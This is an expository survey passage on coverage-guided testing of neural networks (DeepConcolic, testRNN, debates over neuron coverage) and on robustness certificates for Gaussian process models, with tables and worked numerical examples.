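Sun and colleagues compared their tool, DeepConcolic, with DeepXplore, which needs several networks for the same task. Each tool began with one random image. The table shows the neuron coverage each reached.

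| Images | DeepConcolic, L∞ | DeepConcolic, L0 | DeepXplore, range over three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.60% | 95.91% | 80.77–82.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.98% | 98.63% | 77.56–83.25% |

DeepXplore's three settings change the lighting, cover part of the image or black out small areas. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while the DeepConcolic experiments had a time limit of twelve hours, so DeepConcolic's higher coverage may partly reflect the extra computing time. On CIFAR-10 with L∞, DeepConcolic's advantage over DeepXplore's best setting is under two percentage points.

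The next table gives the share of DeepConcolic's tests that were adversarial examples, with the smallest distance it found in brackets. DeepConcolic counted only examples within 0.3 in L∞ or 100 pixels in L0. Neuron boundary coverage requires tests that push a neuron's value above or below set bounds, to reach unusual behaviour.

| Criterion | MNIST, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L∞ | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
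|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 13.93% (0.0039) | 0.79% (0.0039) | 0.53% (1) | 5.59% (1) |
| Sign-sign | 0.02% (0.1215) | 0.36% (0.0039) | Too slow | Too slow |
| Neuron boundary | 0.20% (0.0806) | 7.71% (0.0113) | 0.09% (1) | 4.13% (1) |

A distance of 0.0039 is one grey level, so in both norms some images failed after the smallest possible change. The percentages are harder to interpret. With neuron coverage on MNIST, the share in L∞ is 26 times that in L0, while on CIFAR-10 the share in L0 is seven times that in L∞. Each comparison uses the same network, so the difference comes from how the tool makes its tests.

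The figures are also not a fair comparison of the criteria, because the neuron coverage runs started from one image, while the runs for the other two criteria started from 1,000 and covered only some of the neurons. Still, nothing in them suggests that the more demanding sign-sign criterion makes a test more likely to expose an error.

The same experiments showed how far random sampling can underestimate a Lipschitz constant. For one MNIST image, Sun and colleagues drew a million random pairs of nearby inputs, and the steepest change in the network's output gave an estimate of 3.23. A directed search, which moves one input at a time to increase the difference between their outputs, reached 10.38.

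### What the MC/DC-style tests found

Sun and colleagues trained ten fully connected networks on MNIST, each at least 97% accurate, and used linear programming on a laptop to generate tests for the four criteria adapted from MC/DC.

| Criterion | Coverage over the ten networks | Test pairs that were adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
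| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

Pairs in deeper layers tended to be harder to cover, and the three networks with the lowest sign-sign coverage each had five hidden layers. Most of the adversarial examples came from tests of the middle layers. Sun and colleagues also tried a version of sign-sign coverage that needs less computation because it considers only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision. It gave similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples.

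The figures for value-sign and value-value coverage are high partly because Sun and colleagues, to save time, did not specify how much the condition's value had to change. Without that requirement, a single pair of tests covers a decision for all its conditions at once if the decision changes as required and every neuron in the previous layer keeps its sign. Such a pair shows nothing about the effect of any particular condition.

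Linear programming becomes too slow for networks with millions of neurons, so Sun and colleagues use a gradient search for those. The search starts from a slightly altered copy of an image. It moves the copy closer to the original if too many other neurons have changed sign, and further away if the required change hasn't happened yet. The search may miss a suitable input even when one exists. On a CIFAR-10 network, it brought sign-sign coverage above 90%.

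They also ran it on VGG16, where they sampled 2,000 pairs of features. Each feature was an arbitrary group of neurons. When groups contained up to 0.1% of a layer's neurons, 10.5% of the resulting tests were adversarial, compared with 14.6% when groups contained up to 1%. The smaller groups led to smaller changes in the image. In one example, the network labelled a picture of a traffic light as a lipstick. Around half of the pixels changed, each very slightly.

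Combining sign-value coverage with neuron boundaries, using groups of up to 10% of a layer, raised the adversarial share to 22.7%. These examples were much further from the original images, with an average L∞ distance of 3.49 and a standard deviation of 3.88. A higher adversarial share can therefore mean only that the tests changed the images more.

Sun and colleagues consider a network robust if its tests reach high coverage and contain few adversarial examples. A solver built each test to satisfy a requirement, so the tests are not a sample from any distribution of inputs, and the proportion that are adversarial is not a failure probability. If 5.8% of the test pairs are adversarial, the network could still fail on a different percentage of the images it will meet, or of random perturbations. The sampling guarantees behind statistical model checking do not apply to these tests.

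Coverage is also a proportion, but of test requirements satisfied rather than of inputs. *Towards Certification of Deep Learning* (Huang, 2022) classifies testing as falsification, the search for evidence of a model's weaknesses, but also lists coverage-guided testing as a verification technique. The experiments support only the description of testing as falsification. Later studies of these criteria examined whether higher coverage helps to find faults.

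### The DeepConcolic tool

The DeepConcolic tool combined these methods. In *DeepConcolic*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019) presented it as the first concolic testing tool for networks and the first testing tool to let users investigate particular parts of a network. Users choose a criterion, a distance and a set of layers, and the tool selects a matching search method. It tests only feed-forward classifiers, and its neuron-based criteria work only on ReLU layers.

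The example runs in Berthier and colleagues' tutorial show how much DeepConcolic's running time varies. The network they test classifies pictures of clothing and has about 155,000 parameters. In a neuron coverage run that changed individual pixels, DeepConcolic completed 100 rounds in under a minute, raised coverage from 36% to 57%, and generated 92 tests, four of them adversarial. Another run used linear programming and the L∞ norm and was restricted to the first ReLU layer. Ten rounds took up to 15 minutes and raised coverage from 37.5% to 37.8%.

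Sign-sign coverage was slower still. Each linear programme typically had over 100,000 constraints, and even with a fast commercial solver, ten rounds took up to 15 minutes, produced three tests and reached 0.0034% coverage. At that pace, full coverage could take about ten months. True coverage may be higher, because the count starts at zero; checking all pairs of the 100 starting images would take too much computation. But the near-complete coverage on the small MNIST networks clearly doesn't carry over to this network, which is itself tiny by current standards.

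*Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) aims to reduce the computation required by testing features the network has learned, instead of individual neurons, which have no clear meaning. The method runs the training data through the network and uses a statistical technique, such as principal component analysis, to summarise each layer's values in a few numbers. It treats these numbers as hidden features and divides the range of each into intervals.

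The result is a Bayesian network, a graph of random variables with a table of probabilities for each one. The probabilities describe how often the intervals occur in a set of data, and the neural network's weights stay fixed, unlike those of a Bayesian neural network. In one example, if the two features of one layer fall in particular intervals, a feature of the next layer falls in its lower interval with probability 0.05.

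This gives two new criteria. The first requires the tests to reach every interval of every feature often enough that none is rare. The second also requires the tests to combine each interval with every combination of intervals in the previous layer. By default, DeepConcolic uses two features per layer and two intervals per feature, giving four combinations per layer. A layer of 100 ReLU neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns, so there are far fewer cases to cover, but much of the detail is lost, and two inputs can fall in the same intervals and still get different classes.

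Berthier and colleagues also propose using the Bayesian network to monitor a deployed system for unusual inputs or a lasting shift in the data. The Bayesian network is a finite probabilistic model, so it resembles PRISM's models more than anything in DLV or DeepGame does. But it leaves out some information about the neural network, so a property that holds for the Bayesian network may not hold for the neural network.

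The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) says that concolic methods still concentrate on the activation of individual neurons, and that this shallow view of a network's behaviour makes them less effective. The Bayesian criteria were an attempt to overcome this limit. DeepConcolic can also reject tests that are too far from the training data. This helps with sensor readings, because a small change to each number can still produce an impossible combination.

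DeepConcolic is free to use under an open-source licence, and Huang was still directing audiences to it in October 2022. But its main purpose was to support academic experiments, and the March 2021 tutorial recommends running it in a protected environment because unexpected uses could, at worst, delete whole directories. The installation instructions require Python 3.7, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2023, and fixed versions of several libraries from the same period. Anyone installing it in 2026 will have to recreate that environment or update the code.

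## Testing recurrent networks, and whether coverage finds faults

DeepConcolic tests networks that process each input on its own. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, such as the words of a film review, and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Its answer can depend on the order of the items, so a fault may appear only after a particular sequence of hidden states. Tests that activate every neuron may still miss that sequence.

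The Liverpool group built a tool called testRNN for testing recurrent neural networks. *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the fuller of two accounts of the tool, defines three criteria for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the most widely used type. Xiaowei Huang is the paper's last author.

### From states to symbols

At each step, an LSTM updates a long-term memory and produces an output, h, which acts as its short-term memory. The update depends on "gates", which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate controls how much old memory the LSTM keeps. A value of 1 keeps all of it, despite the gate's name, and a value of 0 erases it.

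These lists are too long to test number by number, so testRNN reduces each to a single figure per step. For the forget gate, it takes the average. For h, it adds up the positive entries to get P and the negative entries to get N, then uses |P + N| as the aggregate. The three criteria are built on such figures:

- Boundary coverage requires, for each step, a test in which the figure comes close to an extreme of its range in the training data.
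- Step-wise coverage requires, for each step, a test in which h changes sharply. The change is |P − previous P| + |N − previous N|.
- Temporal coverage requires tests that produce every possible pattern of high, middling and low figures over a stretch of steps.

Take the review "The film was fun but horrible" and an imaginary LSTM whose output has only two entries, both 0 at the start.

| Word | Output h | Aggregate | Change |
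|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.2 |
| film | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| was | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| fun | (0.8, −0.1) | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| but | (0.7, −0.2) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| horrible | (0.1, −0.8) | 0.7 | 1.2 |

For step-wise coverage, testRNN rescales the changes so that the smallest change in the training data becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. If the smallest were 0 and the largest 1.5, "fun" would score 0.4 and "horrible" 0.8. Huang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6, so this review covers only the sixth step, "horrible".

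To measure temporal coverage, the method divides the review into three pairs of words and averages the aggregate within each pair, which gives 0, 0.4 and 0.6. It then subtracts the training mean and divides by the standard deviation. If these are 0.4 and 0.2, the results are −2, 0 and 1. Values below −0.43 become a, values above 0.43 become c, and anything between becomes b, because these limits cut a normal distribution into three equal parts. The review becomes abc, one of 3³ = 27 possible patterns. The experiments used five segments and three letters, which makes 243 patterns.

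The rounding loses a lot of information. If the last word had left h at (0.8, −0.1), the aggregate would still be 0.7 and the pattern still abc, although h would be strongly positive instead of strongly negative. A passing test for abc is therefore little evidence about other sequences with the same pattern.

### Mutation and search

testRNN makes tests by altering training examples, called seeds. It adds random noise to images and video frames. In film reviews, it replaces words with synonyms, or inserts, swaps or deletes words. Some networks read molecules written as text strings, and for these it rewrites the string so that it still describes the same molecule. For images, video and text, adversarial examples must stay within a set distance of their seeds, as in DeepConcolic.

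When random changes stop raising coverage, the tool switches to a genetic algorithm. It takes the test closest to meeting an uncovered condition, makes random variants of it, keeps the closest ones and repeats. The review above misses the pattern abb by 0.57 because its last value is 1 and the range for b ends at 0.43. The search would keep variants that reduce this gap.

The shorter account, *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), avoided using the criteria as targets, to prevent "gaming against criteria". The later experiments show what targeting gains. Huang and colleagues ran both random changes and targeted search from 200 seeds on four LSTMs: one that reads MNIST digits row by row, one that judges film reviews, one that predicts how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and one that recognises actions in UCF101 videos. Each cell below gives the result for random changes, then for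 targeted search.

| Data | Tests | Step-wise coverage | Temporal coverage | Adversarial examples | Seeds that led to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 52%, 100% | 66%, 79% | 226, 244 | 18, 32 |
| Reviews | 10,000 | 40%, 58% | 77%, 82% | 308, 367 | 88, 97 |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 100%, 100% | 91%, 95% | 812, 834 | 190, 194 |
| Videos | 10,000 | 90%, 100% | 31%, 66% | 3,613, 4,201 | 112, 156 |

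Targeting also brought boundary coverage to 100% on all four networks, but it raised the number of adversarial examples by only 3% to 19%. The best result was on digits, where the adversarial examples came from nearly twice as many seeds. However, the average change to the image was also 27% larger, which may explain part of the gain.

Boundary and temporal coverage were higher when the seeds were more varied. With seeds from a single digit class, 5,000 tests reached 93% neuron coverage but only 10% boundary coverage and 38% temporal coverage. With seeds from all ten classes, boundary coverage rose to 95% and temporal coverage to 79%.

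Huang and colleagues also tested the criteria on a network with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into it. The network classified 98.7% of clean digits correctly, but gave the attacker's chosen class whenever a small trigger mark appeared. Adding triggered digits to the data for one class raised step-wise coverage from 18% to 25% and temporal coverage from 30% to 33%, while adding clean test digits changed neither. In a network without the backdoor, triggered digits added no more coverage than clean ones. The effect is small, since the step-wise increases for the three classes tested correspond to one or two of an image's 28 rows. The experiment also relied on having triggered digits to add, which a real tester would lack. Huang and colleagues claim only that the criteria are sensitive to backdoor inputs, not that they can detect a backdoor reliably.

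Oddly, given the PRISM connection, a rival team brought Markov models into this kind of testing. *DeepCruiser* (2018) turns a recurrent network into an abstract model of states and transitions, and measures how many of them the tests visit. Huang and colleagues object that nobody knows how faithful such a model is to the network. They compared testRNN with DeepStellar, a later tool from the DeepCruiser team, using 100,000 tests each on MNIST. testRNN found 1,830 adversarial examples with targeted search, against 1,661 for DeepStellar's better setting. With random changes testRNN still found 1,778, so most of its lead did not depend on targeting.

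### Coverage as a guide for search

*DeepXplore* (2017) presented neuron coverage as a far better measure of thorough testing than code coverage. Researchers soon questioned whether such tools found faults because of coverage. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued from a preliminary study that the tools more likely found them through the search for adversarial inputs that usually accompanies coverage. testRNN's random runs fit this explanation, since they found most of the faults without targeting any coverage criterion.

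Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on a larger scale. To find errors and raise neuron coverage together, they modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewards activity spread evenly across a layer's neurons. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, two of which steer cars. The eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds for counting a neuron as active gave 64 correlations for each property they studied.

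| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Spreads outputs evenly over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

These figures count against neuron coverage, but the threshold for support was high. A "strong" correlation had to be at least 0.7, so five correlations between 0.5 and 0.6 for one image classifier, ResNet56, did not count. The extra term also competed with the attacks' original goal. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average without the term and only 35% with it at its greatest strength, but adding any second goal to an attack will often make it less successful at its first. The study is therefore good evidence against maximising neuron coverage during an attack, but weaker evidence against high-coverage test suites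 made in other ways. Harel-Canada and colleagues "do not claim that NC [neuron coverage] is useless", but they warn against making it the objective.

Huang and colleagues defend coverage in the 2021 revision of their paper, arguing that a coverage criterion need not correlate strongly with adversarial examples, which are only one type of defect. They want tests to be varied and natural, so that they expose faults in many regions instead of many copies of one fault. For two seed digits, testRNN's adversarial examples lay in more varied directions from the seed than those from a gradient attack, and they were also closer to it.

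Two seeds are very few, however, and part of the argument is circular because one of the paper's three measures of variety is coverage itself. The synonym lists, the molecule-preserving rewrites and the limit on distance are what make the tests natural, and they would work just as well without the coverage criteria.

A study by Yan and colleagues gives the defenders of coverage better support. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Yan and colleagues doubted that existing criteria are useful for testing networks. But Huang and colleagues point to the study's finding that a network retrained on either coverage-guided tests or gradient attacks may remain vulnerable to the other. If so, the two methods find partly different faults, and a tester has a reason to use both.

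Youcheng Sun, one of testRNN's developers, also worked with Wang, Chen and colleagues on *RobOT*, a more direct approach. It measures how much each test would help to make the network more robust, and uses that measurement to choose tests for retraining.

For language models, the gain from using coverage to guide test generation looks small. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied coverage on transformers (the architecture behind current language models), including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Guiding test generation by the coverage of individual neurons produced slightly more adversarial examples. The paper reports the increase as 4.56% in its abstract and 3.35% in its introduction. Measuring coverage on a large transformer takes a lot of computation, so Ren and colleagues advise weighing that computation against the benefit.

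### Coverage as a stopping rule

A tester who stops at a target coverage score needs a measure that never falls when tests are added and has a known maximum. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that Neural Coverage (NLC), a prominent criterion from 2023, has neither property. NLC measures how widely the neurons' values spread and how strongly they vary together. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its values. If two tests give the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

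NLC's developers had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If 10 and −10 come first, the tool discards 5 and −5 and reports 100. If 5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the larger values are added. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower coverage by up to 10.42%. They accept that NLC can still guide a search, which only has to compare scores, but it doesn't show when to stop.

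testRNN avoids this problem because it works through a fixed list of conditions, and a covered condition stays covered. But the thresholds determine how hard the list is to complete. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds make the conditions easier to meet and lead to fewer tests. The same 100% can therefore reflect very different amounts of testing.

Their results for the film-review network show that a coverage target can be too easy or too hard to reach. Neuron coverage reached 100% with seeds from only one of the two classes, so a tester using it could stop before trying any review from the other. Neuron boundary coverage was still at 1% after 5,000 tests from both classes because the neurons' values stayed within a narrow range, so a tester waiting for 100% might never finish.

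### Coverage as evidence of safety

It is harder still to argue that a network is safe because its tests reached high coverage. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked for a link between the two across 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and produced 75 more by retraining each network separately on the results of each attack. They computed eight coverage criteria and two measures of robustness for every network, then used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares networks in pairs and checks whether the one with higher coverage also tends to be more robust.

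Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and concluded that raising coverage doesn't help to make a network more robust. Their robustness measures are rough, though. One combines Lipschitz constants layer by layer and, as with DeepGO, can be very loose. The other only estimates a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. Errors in these measures could hide part of a real link, but a safety case would need positive evidence of that link.

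Li and colleagues give a reason to expect no such link. They found adversarial examples throughout the small regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour, while natural inputs were sparse. One passing test therefore doesn't show that the rest of its region is free of faults, and dividing the space more finely may not help.

Huang and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from operational testing, which builds confidence by imitating normal use. They class their own method as debug testing and don't claim that coverage measures safety. They say that only operational testing, which requires an operational profile, can give confidence in a system's reliability.

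Any new input may raise coverage. Researchers have nevertheless taken the rise that adversarial inputs often cause as a sign that coverage criteria respond to faults. To separate the effect of faults from that of novelty in language models, Ren and colleagues compared erroneous inputs with merely noisy ones. The erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage, which suggests that the criteria were mostly responding to novelty. Coverage was a better measure of variety, tracking the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and criterion, and the range of categories in 30. Testers may therefore use low coverage as a sign that a test set is too narrow, but high coverage is poor evidence that the model is safe.

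## Robustness certificates for Gaussian processes

A coverage score does not give a probability of failure. In September 2018, a year before FUN2MODEL began, the Oxford group published its first probabilistic guarantee for a learned model. The model was a Gaussian process rather than a neural network. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so each draw from it is a curve, or a surface if there are several input variables. The function values at any finite set of input points follow a joint normal distribution.

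A mean function and a kernel define the process. The kernel gives the covariance between the heights at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = σ² · exp(−θ(x − x′)²),

which makes the heights at nearby inputs almost equal and those at distant inputs almost independent. The user picks the kernel before training, and this choice is the prior. Training then favours the functions that fit the data. The resulting posterior is again a Gaussian process, and if the prior mean is zero, its mean and variance at x are

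μ(x) = k(x) · S · y and Σ(x) = k(x, x) − k(x) · S · k(x)ᵀ.

Here k(x) is the vector of covariances between x and the N training inputs, y is the vector of training outputs, and S is the inverse of the N by N matrix of covariances among the training inputs. If the outputs are noisy, a noise term is added to that matrix before it is inverted.

These formulas are the main reason to start with Gaussian processes, because the posterior of a Bayesian neural network usually has no closed form. The group had also used Gaussian processes before. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier application, *Central Limit Model Checking*, which three of the four authors had written with Luca Bortolussi. That earlier work links probabilistic model checking to guarantees for learned models more directly than anything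 in DLV or DeepGame does.

A robustness claim about such a model can concern either a single function drawn from the posterior or the average over all of them, and the two claims need separate certificates. In a simplified case, the posterior holds just two equally likely functions, one rising by 1 across a region and the other falling by 1. The average prediction would then stay the same across the region, even though any function drawn would change by 1.

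### The chance that a drawn function changes

Cardelli and colleagues take a test input x* and a region T around it, and bound the probability that a function f drawn from the posterior falls by more than a threshold δ somewhere in T:

φ = Pr(f(x*) − f(x) > δ for some x in T).

The first version covers only falls in the correct class's score, since a rise does no harm. A second version covers changes in either direction and in several outputs at once.

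Checking each point of T separately doesn't answer this question. In the paper's example, a process has a 0.85 probability of staying below a safety threshold at each of ten independent points, but only a 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197 probability of staying below it at all ten. The values of a Gaussian process at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, so the probability falls more slowly than in this example. But T contains infinitely many points, and there is no general formula for the distribution of the maximum over them.

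The Borell-TIS inequality gets around this. It says that the maximum of a zero-mean Gaussian process exceeds its own expected value by u or more with probability at most

exp(−u² / 2s²),

where s² is the largest variance at any single point. Once the expected maximum is known, large values of the maximum are therefore about as rare as large values of one normal variable.

Dudley's entropy integral bounds the expected maximum. It measures the distance between two inputs by the standard deviation of the difference between their heights. Let N(z) be the number of balls of radius z, in this distance, that it takes to cover T. Then the expected maximum is at most

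E = 12 · ∫ √(ln N(z)) dz,

with z running from 0 to half the largest distance in T. A region that needs many balls has many places where the function can vary more or less independently, and so more chances of an extreme value. If T is a cube with m dimensions and sides of length D, and K is a Lipschitz constant for the new distance, then N(z) is at most (1 + √m · K · D/z)ᵐ.

Write M for the largest fall in the posterior mean across T, and ξ for the largest variance of f(x*) − f(x). The certificate is then

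φ ≤ exp(−(δ − M − E)² / 2ξ),

provided that δ is greater than M + E.

For example, let one input vary over an interval of length 0.2 centred on x*, with K = 0.2 and M = 0.05. The standard deviation of f(x*) − f(x) is at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so we can take ξ = 0.0004. The integral gives E ≈ 0.325. There is no certificate for thresholds δ up to 0.375. The bound is about 0.45 at δ = 0.4 and below 0.001 at δ = 0.45.

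In this example, E is sixteen times the largest standard deviation and accounts for most of the threshold, although Cardelli and colleagues call their bounds tight. E also grows with dimension. If the distance across the cube is as large as K allows, E is about 8.1 × K × D × m, so ten inputs with the same K and D would raise it to 3.2.

### Computing the terms from the kernel

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training input. For the squared-exponential kernel, each value depends only on the squared distance to that training input. Cardelli and colleagues bound this function between two straight lines, then combine the lines across training inputs using the appropriate weights. This gives lower and upper quadratic bounds on the posterior mean, whose minimum and maximum over T are easy to find and give a bound on M. They bound ξ by solving a convex optimisation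 problem with a standard solver.

The paper computes K from the prior alone, because conditioning on data can only reduce the variance of a difference. For the squared-exponential kernel, K is at most √2 · σ if θ is no greater than 1. The supplement bounds the largest distance in T by 2ξ, but ξ is a variance and the distance is a standard deviation, so the bound should be 2√ξ. When ξ is small, using the printed bound would give too low a value for E, and the certificate might not hold.

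The first test was a regression problem with two inputs and 128 training samples. The bounds on φ were consistently smaller around the origin, where the posterior mean is nearly flat and the variance is low, than around (3, 3), where the mean changes quickly and the variance is higher. To check the bounds, Cardelli and colleagues drew 10,000 functions and evaluated each at 2,025 points around the test input. This tends to underestimate φ, since a function can cross the threshold between the points. The bound was closer to the sampled estimate at the origin than at (3, 3).

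### Infinitely wide networks

As the layers of a fully connected neural network with random weights get wider, the distribution of the functions it computes approaches a Gaussian process. For ReLU networks, the kernel can be computed layer by layer from the prior variances of the weights and biases. A certificate for that Gaussian process is therefore an approximate statement about a wide Bayesian network. Cardelli and colleagues acknowledge this, but they give no bound on the error for a network of a particular width.

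They trained Gaussian processes with this kernel on MNIST digits, treating the class labels as numbers to predict. Accuracy ranged from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000. For most of the analysis, they used 1,000 training images and the kernel of a network with two hidden layers. As in the group's earlier work, they used SIFT to pick out patches of each digit and let only the pixels in one patch vary.

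Across three digits and 14 patches, raising the permitted change per pixel from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly doubled the bound for some patches and barely changed it for others. The patches with the highest SIFT ratings were not consistently more or less robust than the rest.

Cardelli and colleagues used the same tools to assess a common defence, which rejects inputs when the model's variance is high. For each digit, they computed the highest variance that changes to one patch could produce, relative to the variance at the original image. This ratio rose with more training images, which should make altered images easier to detect. It fell with more layers, then levelled off, so the defence may work less well for deep networks, though three digits are too few to be strong evidence.

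### How far the averaged prediction can move

In classification, a link function maps the value of each function drawn from the posterior to a number between 0 and 1, and the model averages these numbers to get a class probability. This probability is a deterministic function of the input, with a minimum and maximum over any closed box. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) computes both to any chosen accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to regression, more kernels and another link function. The extended version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022, according to CORDIS.

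Blaas and colleagues describe their guarantee as stronger than the 2018 one because it is not probabilistic. It is a worst-case guarantee, but it applies to the average and does not limit how much individual functions vary. The group thus continued to make worst-case claims after it turned to probabilistic models, and within about eight months it had produced both a probabilistic and a worst-case guarantee for the same kind of model.

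With two classes and the probit link, which is based on the cumulative normal distribution Φ, the probability of class 1 is

π(x) = Φ(μ(x) / √(1/λ² + Σ(x))),

where λ sets the steepness of the link. To bound the minimum of π over a box, the method first bounds μ and Σ there. A higher variance pulls π towards one half. If the lowest possible mean is positive, the worst case therefore combines it with the highest variance, and if it is negative, with the lowest variance.

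Take a model with one input and two training points, at 0 and 2, and let

μ(x) = 2 · exp(−x²) − 1.8 · exp(−(x − 2)²).

The box is the interval from 0 to 1. Let λ = 1, and suppose the variance lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and equals 0.84 at x = 1. The true mean is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 2 × 0.3679 − 1.8 × 0.3679 = 0.074. The method replaces the exponentials with straight lines. It bounds the first exponential from below by the tangent at x² = 0.5, the middle of the range of x². It bounds the second from above by the line joining its two ends, which is exact at x = 1. The tangent gives 0.3033 instead of 0.3679 at x = 1, so the lower bound on the mean is 2 × 0.3033 − 1.8 × 0.3679 = −0.056.

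| Interval | Lower bound on the mean | Lower bound on π |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.056 | 0.481 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.355 | 0.837 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.007 | 0.502 |

Evaluating π at any point gives an upper bound on the minimum, and at x = 1 it is 0.522. Before the split, the minimum is only known to lie between 0.481 and 0.522, so the class might change. On the right half, x² covers a narrower range, so the tangent fits better and its value at x = 1 rises to 0.3345. On the left half, π is at least 0.837, so the minimum must be in the right half, between 0.502 and 0.522. This proves that the model assigns class 1 throughout the interval. If the user wants the minimum to within 0.01, the method splits the right half again.

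The algorithm again uses branch and bound, but splits the input box instead of ReLU units. It takes the box with the lowest bound, halves it along a randomly chosen dimension, and repeats until the gap is small enough. Patanè and colleagues prove that it stops after finitely many steps. As with DeepGame, a user can stop early and keep the current bounds.

The variance does not affect the verdict in this example because, with two classes and a symmetric link such as the probit, π is above one half exactly when the mean is positive. Variance does affect how far the probability moves, and it can change the verdict if there are more classes or if one kind of error matters more than another. It also takes more computation to bound than the mean. Finding the lowest variance exactly is NP-hard, so the method computes a safe underestimate, which requires solving 2N + 1 linear programmes for each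 box. In regression, the certificate concerns only the posterior mean and is much faster to compute.

### Experiments with attacks and approximations

Patanè and colleagues tested two-class models on four datasets: artificial points in the plane, spam emails described by 11 features, the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, and T-shirts and shirts from Fashion-MNIST. The models were between 90% and 98% accurate. For one test input from each dataset, they compared their bounds with GPFGS, an attack that follows the gradient of the model's prediction. They let only ten pixels vary in each image.

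As the box grew, the bounds proved that each of the four inputs had an adversarial example. The attack missed the ones for the artificial point and the digit. Near the artificial point, the gradient led away from the class boundary, so a larger step could not help. On the clothing image, the attack found an adversarial example but underestimated the worst change in probability. The attack did well on the spam email, where the model is close to linear. A failed search is therefore poor evidence of robustness, as it is with DLV, though four inputs are too few to tell how often such attacks fail.

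The posterior of a Gaussian process classifier is not Gaussian, so it must be approximated by a Gaussian before formulas for Gaussian posteriors can be used. Patanè and colleagues compared two approximations. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the posterior's peak, while expectation propagation (EP) matches the posterior more globally and is usually more accurate. For 50 test inputs from each dataset, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest class probability in a box around the input. The gaps were consistently smaller with EP, and about a fifth as large on the artificial data and the digits. Tuning the kernel's parameters for longer also reduced the gaps.

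They conclude that a more accurate posterior makes a model more robust, whereas other researchers have found that higher accuracy in deep networks can go with lower robustness. But a small gap is not always good, because a model that gives every input a probability of one half has no gap.

Sparse approximations reduce computation by summarising the training data with a smaller set of inducing points. Patanè and colleagues tested three (FIC, DTC and VAR) with 250 to 7,500 training images and 100 to 500 inducing points.

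| Approximation | Effect of more training images on robustness |
|---|---|
| FIC | Generally improved |
| VAR | Generally improved, but numerical problems appeared above 2,500 images |
| DTC | Slightly worse on digits, unchanged on clothing |

The number of inducing points had little effect on robustness. Sparse models are also faster to certify, because the method has to bound the kernel only at the inducing points. The certificate covers the approximate model that the software runs, but doesn't bound the difference between that model and the exact posterior. The same is true for the Laplace and EP approximations.

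Patanè and colleagues also used the bounds to measure how much each input feature matters, and compared the results with LIME, a popular tool that explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around it. On the artificial data, LIME got the direction of both features' effects wrong over longer distances. On six images, changing pixels in LIME's order of importance made the model look more robust than it was. Finding an adversarial example this way sometimes took more than three times as many changes as with the order based on the bounds.

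### Dimension, data and the prior

In the worst case, the computation needed for branch and bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary, as it does for DeepGO's nested searches. Halving the range of each of the 196 pixels in a 14 by 14 digit image just once gives about 10⁵⁹ regions, which is why the image experiments changed only selected pixels. With more than two classes, the method also divides the space of function values into a grid with on the order of 1/εᵐ cells for m classes and accuracy ε, or about a million cells for three classes and an accuracy of 0.01.

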